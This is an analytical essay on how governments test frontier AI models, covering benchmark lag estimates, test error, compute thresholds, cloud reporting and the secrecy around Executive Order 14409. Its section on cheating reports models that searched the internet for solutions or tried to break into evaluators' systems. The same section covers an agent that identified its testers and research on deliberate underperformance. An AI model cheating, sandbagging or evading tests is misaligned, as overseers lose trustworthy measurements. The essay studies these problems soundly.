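When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its technical paper put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On 1 May, CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months.

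DeepSeek's test scores made V4 Pro look more capable than the firm's own estimate did. CAISI judged that, on those scores alone, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek therefore seems to have discounted its own scores, though by less than CAISI did.

CAISI arrived at its figure by borrowing a method from school testing, in which examiners use pupils' answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are AI models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model completes the task is:

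p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success.

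V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI converted V4 Pro's score into a lag by checking when American models had reached the same level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference between the two estimates:

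| Test | Subject | Availability of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | Public | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Selected by CAISI from a university's training platform | 46% | 32%, estimated from part of the test |
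| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Withheld by CAISI | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | Withheld, but some outsiders may have seen them | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests of science and mathematics but was 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. A firm may leave out tests on which its model does badly, and its training data may contain the answers to public tests. Neither has to involve dishonesty, and V4 Pro may simply be worse at the kinds of work the last three cover.

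Test conditions can also favour one model over another. CAISI limited each hacking task to a million tokens, using its own weighted count, and gave all the models the same simple agent program. To rule out errors in its set-up, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the firm's result on GPQA-Diamond. That was a sensible check, but GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so it can't show whether the agent program got the best out of V4 Pro on long tasks.

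Britain's AISI tested the same model separately. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on short cyber tasks. On the 32-step range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. The firm's estimate therefore fits AISI's results on short tasks, while CAISI's better fits the result on the range. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models because staff made no special effort to adapt their tools to these models.

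Cost also complicates the comparison. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would narrow the gap if V4 Pro had a small chance of success each time, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

Critics have questioned CAISI's motives as well as its methods. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap between the United States and China, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. The worry is reasonable because the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the centre is also supposed to advance American leadership in AI.

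CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. This doesn't rule out bias in how it drew up the list, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench while CAISI withholds the tasks. AISI's result on the range offers some reassurance that the eight-month gap was not made up. Whether the gap is widening is still disputed, though the Council on Foreign Relations also thought it might be.

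CAISI at least published enough detail for people to debate its findings. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. His letter asked them to let publication continue as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre did publish a joint assessment with AISI the following month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, was well behind the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A joint test lets two institutes pool their staff, but it gives outsiders one result instead of two they could compare.

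### Where the errors come from

Stopping a test too early is the best-documented source of error. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only when testers allowed at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A task that would take a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the attacks that worry governments most.

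More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. AISI now tests models at several budgets, so officials can see whether a score was still rising when testing stopped. If it was, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

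Tests also become too easy. Once several models score close to 100%, a much better one can look only slightly better. Epoch found that this had hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 until researchers released harder benchmarks. AISI built its hardest range after April, and models had solved it by December. An institute has to keep making harder tests to measure the same ability, and scores on each new test can't be compared with older models' scores on earlier ones.

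Some tasks are faulty. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 known flaws, but its creators told Epoch that probably only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. A model that succeeded on 300 would score 33%, despite solving about half of the solvable tasks. Unsolvable tasks make every model look weaker. Other faults can make a model look stronger, and Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with little time may report an alarming result that they would have corrected if they could have rerun the test.

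Results from the ranges can overstate or understate what a model could do against a real network. The ranges have no defenders, which makes them easier to attack. AISI plans to reduce this difference by adding active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. But a criminal group can also help its model when it gets stuck, and can keep trying for months. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents could break into a real company, although it involved hundreds of agents and different models from the one AISI had tested in April.

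### Models that cheat or hold back

Cheating is the most likely reason for a government test to overestimate a model. AISI caught five models trying to cheat, and one of them, GPT-5.4, tried in about 14% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers outside the exercise.

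In one case, AISI staff had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A score of zero would not have measured the skill the task was meant to test, but officials learned something about the model's persistence from the record of its attempt.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains why cheating is hard to catch. The institute searched the records with another AI model, which may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. When questioned, the tested models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention cheating in the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

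AISI believes that no undetected cheating has raised its published scores, but it can't be certain, because the people reading the test records could have missed some. CAISI faces the same problem, and built a tool to search the records of its past tests, according to Keller and colleagues. Checking takes time that testers may not have before a release. AISI reports that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

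The opposite danger is that a model does worse than it could because it recognises a test. Such recognition is clearly possible. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who ran the environment. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. It therefore had the information it would have needed to behave differently in a test, though this doesn't mean that it would have underperformed.

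The best recent evidence on detecting deliberate underperformance comes from an exercise that AISI published in December 2025. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

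The models in this exercise had been trained to underperform, so it can't show how often frontier models do so without such training. No institute appears to have published how often it detects such underperformance in its real tests. If a model scores unexpectedly low and has shown signs of recognising the test, officials have good reason to ask for further training and a second test before they rely on the score.

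## Computing power for the state's own tests and for tracking training

Longer tests, more attempts and further training would correct many of the errors in government results, but they all take a lot of computing power. Several governments now have machines that can do part of this work. The use of computing power is also evidence of training, because training a frontier model requires running thousands of specialised chips for weeks, which leaves traces such as bills, power connections and cooling towers.

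### Public machines

Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast for AI work as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of capacity. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts it 11th in the world in November 2025, on a ranking that most AI firms don't enter. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* also lists Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, and includes a promise to expand public capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

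AISI has priority access to these machines. Many others want to use them, including heart researchers, start-ups and a project that tracks sick cattle, so priority matters when a firm gives testers only a week. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers a single project up to 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, which is as much as the whole machine provides in nearly 11 days.

The US National AI Research Resource and JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, mainly serve researchers and companies rather than officials who test models. The American scheme shares out time on machines owned by public bodies and companies. Its pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to NSF, the federal science agency that runs it. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch 2026). JUPITER, which is in Germany, has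 about 24,000 GH200 chips.

All of these are small by industry standards. Epoch AI projected in June that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in July, 200 times the size of Isambard-AI. The computing power of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months.

A government doesn't need anything that large to study open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Isambard-AI's chips are in groups of four, and each group has about 864 gigabytes of memory, so staff can run the model on a few groups and use others to run more test attempts in parallel. They can also train small models with a known flaw to see whether their tests detect it, as AISI's researchers did when they studied deliberate underperformance.

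A public machine can also host the simulated network that a closed model attacks and the software that checks the records for cheating. But the model itself stays on the firm's servers, so testers still need the firm's permission, however many chips their government owns.

### What a thorough test costs

Testing one AI agent thoroughly now costs tens of thousands of dollars. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a research project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. Running each test eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. Repeated runs can show that an agent is much less reliable than a single run suggests. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight.

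Evaluators have found ways to make simple question-and-answer tests 100 to 200 times cheaper by dropping questions that hardly affect the ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best methods cut the cost by a factor of only about three and a half, according to the same article, because each task is a long piece of work.

These sums are still small compared with what a determined attacker could spend. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026) that evaluations of catastrophic risks typically have budgets below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million running a model. Each of AISI's attempts on its 32-step range with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A single $10 million test would use up the American testing centre's annual budget.

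Brown's employer sells this kind of computing, but AISI's results at higher token limits support the argument. Governments also have a reason to pay for a few very expensive tests. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive test now could show officials what ordinary criminals will be able to afford later.

### Estimating the size of a training run

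The usual estimate of training compute is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

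An outsider who doesn't know those numbers can instead estimate the total number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the firm achieves, and the running time. Suppose a firm runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the firm achieves 40% of that, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

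The 4.8 × 10²⁵ model is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in California's law and the rescinded American reporting rule. The 100,000 chips could pass the European threshold in three days and the Californian one in 29. But the hardware estimate gives only the largest possible training run. The same chips could train the 4.8 × 10²⁵ model in two weeks and spend the other 11 weeks on experiments or on serving customers.

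The same assumptions give a rough maximum for real sites:

| Site | Approximate size in H100s | Most it could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Officials can use both methods to check a firm's account. DeepSeek reported that V3, its model of December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It also reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about a third of its top speed, which is plausible. Because DeepSeek supplied all the data, the check shows only that its figures are consistent with each other. The figures also leave out the experiments that came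 before the final run.

### Why compute is a rough guide to capability

DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, which it released in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, although its training compute was well below even the European threshold.

One reason is that training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a firm could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ a little over two years earlier. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the cost of running finished models to reach a given score on a broad index of AI tests was falling about 73-fold a year. Better algorithms, smaller models and better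 chips contributed. Other ways of averaging the same data gave rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Firms also train their models after the main run, for instance by rewarding them for solving problems step by step. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics tests, models with this "reasoning" training did as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. California's threshold counts the operations used in later training, but their number doesn't measure how much that training improved the model.

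More computing at the time of use can make up for less in training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with about a tenth of the training compute could reach the same score on a science test by using 14 times as many tokens. AISI's researchers found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that raising the token limit from one million to ten million added an average of nearly 12 percentage points to scores on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

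A firm can also train its model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. DeepSeek compared this with direct reinforcement learning on a model of 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead on examples from the larger R1. The smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute DeepSeek used for R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

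Training compute still matters. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens eventually stopped improving scores, and that models trained with more compute generally scored higher whatever the token limit. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor way to decide which are dangerous. EU law allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and letting a firm whose model is above it argue that the model poses none.

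### What cloud providers could report

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which therefore have their own records of how much computing each developer used and when. These are among the few records of a firm's training that come from outside the firm.

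*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers could tell a government. Providers already have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. From this, they could probably calculate how much compute a job used and distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model. Training typically keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, whereas the load on a finished model rises and falls during the day with customer use. Providers couldn't see what data a model was training on, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

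Such reports could arrive early, since a provider would know about a large training run while it was under way. They might also hint at internal deployment. If a firm was running models on many more chips than its customers' use could explain, officials could ask what the firm was using the rest for.

Officials could easily misread the totals, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to research and training and half to serving users. In 2024, most of the computing for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. An official who assumed that all of OpenAI's chips were training one model would overestimate the model's size many times over.

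Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres, so a report from them as providers would be another self-report. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover this internal use. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have large investments in the developers that rent from them, so they may not want to cause those developers trouble.

The rescinded Biden order would also have made American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers train highly capable models, but no such rule took effect. In the EU, the developer itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

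### Watching foreign developers

American officials can't demand records from a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but they can study it in satellite images. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, researchers followed one such site from the clearing of the land in 2023. They judged that buildings were in operation when blurred colours on the cooling fans indicated that the fans were moving, or, in one case, when cars were parked outside. They estimated the power supply from the size of the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from company statements and what Huawei could supply. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s by August 2026, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

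Estimates like this are approximate. Epoch AI believes its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), and the chip count adds further uncertainty. Its tracking covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September. Even a perfect estimate couldn't show whether Horinger's chips were training one large model or twenty small ones, or answering customers' questions.

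Chip production and sales figures help narrow estimates of how much computing power developers could have. Huawei's output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That roughly limits what Chinese developers could do with Huawei's chips, but they may also buy Nvidia chips legally, obtain smuggled ones, or rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power unless cloud providers identify their customers.

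It can be hard to establish which chips a developer used to train a model, even after the model is released. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it had used some of them in training. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not say at which stage, so the chips might have done the main run or only some of the lighter work afterwards. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that such trading firms often run their own data centres. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no cloud provider to report on it.

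### Staying below a threshold

A firm that wanted to avoid notice could divide its training between cloud providers. For example, it could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three companies, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would record 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the Californian threshold, and only someone with all three records could calculate the total.

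Alternatively, the firm could start from another developer's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The firm could also distil a stronger model, or move its training to a country that doesn't track it. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential to their scheme because firms could move their training abroad.

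Leading developers have little to gain from such tricks. A site the size of Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in less than three days, so staying below that total would mean giving up most of their advantage. Evasion would make more sense for a smaller firm or one building a narrow model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that specialised models trained with little compute could also have dangerous capabilities, and no threshold aimed at frontier models would catch them.

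### Privacy and cost

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover many more people with no connection to frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a proposal for an international body to monitor every training run above 10²² operations. A hundred modern chips could reach that in about three days, so the rule would cover many university laboratories.

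Sastry and colleagues accept that monitoring could threaten personal privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever holds the records. They recommend exempting small-scale AI computing from monitoring. The risk to trade secrets is particularly awkward when a cloud provider competes with its customer, as Google does with Anthropic, which rents its chips. If Google had to inspect Anthropic's work closely to report on it, Google might learn how Anthropic trains its models. A report of total chip-hours would reveal much less, and would need little beyond the provider's existing billing data. Heim and colleagues hope that new security techniques will eventually let customers prove more detailed facts without revealing their code. They also warn that foreign customers, especially governments, might avoid American providers that had to report on them.

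The main objection to public machines is their cost. Britain expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, more than five times AISI's annual budget. That is reasonable for a national research programme but hard to justify for model testing alone. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate Hugging Face uses in its estimates, a government could rent 1.4 million chip-hours for $3.5 million, but it would probably be renting from a company with a financial interest in one of the models it wanted to test.

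## Who receives the findings

The people who defend government networks, supervise banks or write laws rarely work at the agency that tests AI models, so they can use the results only if the agency shares them. In the United States, results became harder for them to get in 2026, as the White House made hacking by AI models a subject for classified testing, told its civilian testing centre to stop publishing reports, and kept its rules for reviewing new models secret.

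### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
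3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a firm planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

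The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, advises on the design of this process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult the department about a particular model.

A firm may never learn how its model performed, because agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a firm cannot see or contest the benchmark. The order also creates no rights that a firm could enforce in court.

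Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance permission for new models, but this clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that firms will now see the voluntary programme as compulsory. If so, officials may get access to more models than the order's wording suggests.

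The order provides for some recipients and leaves others out:

| Recipient | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The classified tests and the final decision on each model | How to test an unreleased model if its developer refuses access |
| National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA | Consultation before the decision | Whether they see the full results |
| Developers and researchers | Assessments "as appropriate" | Whether a firm learns its own model's result |
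| Trusted partners | Early use of the model | How officials select them |
| States, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks | CISA's help in getting covered models, where appropriate | Who pays |
| Congress | No provision | Whether anyone briefs it |
| Allied governments | No provision | Whether they may have the model or the results |

### Risks other than hacking

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. The order doesn't assign any agency to test for that. In practice, CAISI covers biological and chemical risks through its voluntary agreements with developers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The risk that a developer loses control of a model is covered mainly by firms' own reports, some of which California law requires,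 and by the AI Office in Europe.

The order focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. This continues what the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to security against outside threats.

The framework that officials finished in August may cover more than the order does. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A biological weapon would be a national security risk, but Nolan was told that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and under the order the NSA still designates models by their cyber capabilities.

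### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, described the background as growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

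Competition between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger centre the week before.

Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking for publication to continue. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

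The security argument for the pause is weakest for reports like those on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a government report on one reveals little about the model that an attacker couldn't find out, though it might reveal something about the government's methods. A report on an unreleased American model could do more harm, because thieves could learn from it which model was worth stealing.

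Publication has resumed at least in part. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained about gaps in CAISI's output, citing reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation, which matters for detecting disinformation. But the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and it is unclear whether officials have formally lifted the pause.

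### The secret framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had met its deadline for the voluntary framework, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving researchers, policymakers and American allies to guess at them.

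Some of the contents leaked, and Nolan reported that developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials would then be less likely to test a weaker version than the one in use, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. But they would also learn of a model later, when the firm's staff might already have used it for months.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the firm's own employees would have limited use of it. These restrictions could reduce the risks of internal deployment for up to 30 days, but they also give a firm a reason not to take part if its engineers rely on the model.

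The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so officials would get no early look at a new open model from an American firm.

Secrecy may also discourage participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry worried that firms that had not been briefed would not submit their models because they knew too little about the process. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

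### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the participants' names and the terms for taking part, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It also quotes a White House official who reportedly said in August that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

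The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) could learn little more from it than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer were involved in the discussions.

In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

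The government did have to supply an index of the records, which reveals a little:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- For the legal basis of the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the government cited only a draft executive order from May.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers between June and September, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

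The government withheld these names because it had drawn them from confidential customer lists. This suggests that early access depends partly on who already buys from the developer. A small water company that isn't a customer could be left out, however much it needs the help.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets. That exemption covers only properly classified records, and the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, which American rules allow in some cases even after someone has requested a document. The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberations, a weaker argument for a finished document that officials have already discussed with companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November.

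### Should the findings be secret?

The NSA has the same reasons as AISI to keep its test tasks secret from firms and attackers. It can also build tests from weaknesses it has found through intelligence work, which CAISI could never put in a public benchmark.

A classified report can give cleared officials more detail than a public one, including the exact steps of a successful attack. Firms may also be more willing to hand over trade secrets if they trust the agency to protect them. Staff at IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, welcomed the classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic approach to security risks.

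But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. CAISI published the list of benchmarks it used to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, so critics could challenge the estimate. Nobody outside the government can examine an NSA designation this way. Suppose a third of the agency's tasks were impossible, as may be true of ExploitGym, and the threshold was 70%. A model that solved every solvable task would score 67% and not be designated.

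Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar objection in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, saying the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Secrecy also doesn't guarantee the information is safe. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal computer systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

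Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't repeat the contents in a public debate or ask an uncleared expert to check them. Protect Democracy points out that Congress had to decide whether to renew the legal protections behind Gold Eagle without knowing how the clearinghouse worked. Published results would give supporters and opponents of a bill the same evidence. Several senators have written to ask the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

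Some of this information could be public without exposing the tests. De Mooy suggests keeping the benchmark classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also publish the number of attempts and the computing limits for each test, as AISI did for Mythos Preview while withholding the tasks. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident.

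Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes another check. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standard. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

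The research centres could find faulty tasks or badly chosen thresholds without revealing either to the public, which makes this one of the more practical proposals. But they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the department that funds much of their work, and a centre might hesitate to embarrass an important client. Its findings would probably be classified, so Congress would see them only if somebody had a duty to pass them on.

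### Agencies and allies without access

CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian federal networks, reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic restricted the model in April. CISA's staff therefore couldn't use it to search those networks for flaws or see for themselves how urgent the repairs were. Two months later, Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to help other agencies, states and small hospitals get access to models of this kind.

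National security staff may find access easier. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Access widened on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, a newer model, to roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The government hasn't published the list, so outsiders can't check whether CISA was on it.

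European authorities and central banks also reportedly lacked access to Mythos Preview. A central bank without access can ask the banks it supervises how quickly they patch their software, but it can't find out what the model would do to its own payment system. When the Commerce Department lifted its remaining controls on 30 June, foreign governments could again use Fable 5, the public version, as ordinary customers. The safeguards on Fable 5 would still prevent them from learning much about how well it could attack a network.

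Britain was better placed because AISI had tested Mythos Preview itself. AISI's public report gave every other government the same independent evidence, including those without their own institute. AISI also shares some of its testing software, so a small country can run similar tests on any model it can access. But AISI's confidentiality arrangements with firms may prevent it from passing unpublished results to an ally.

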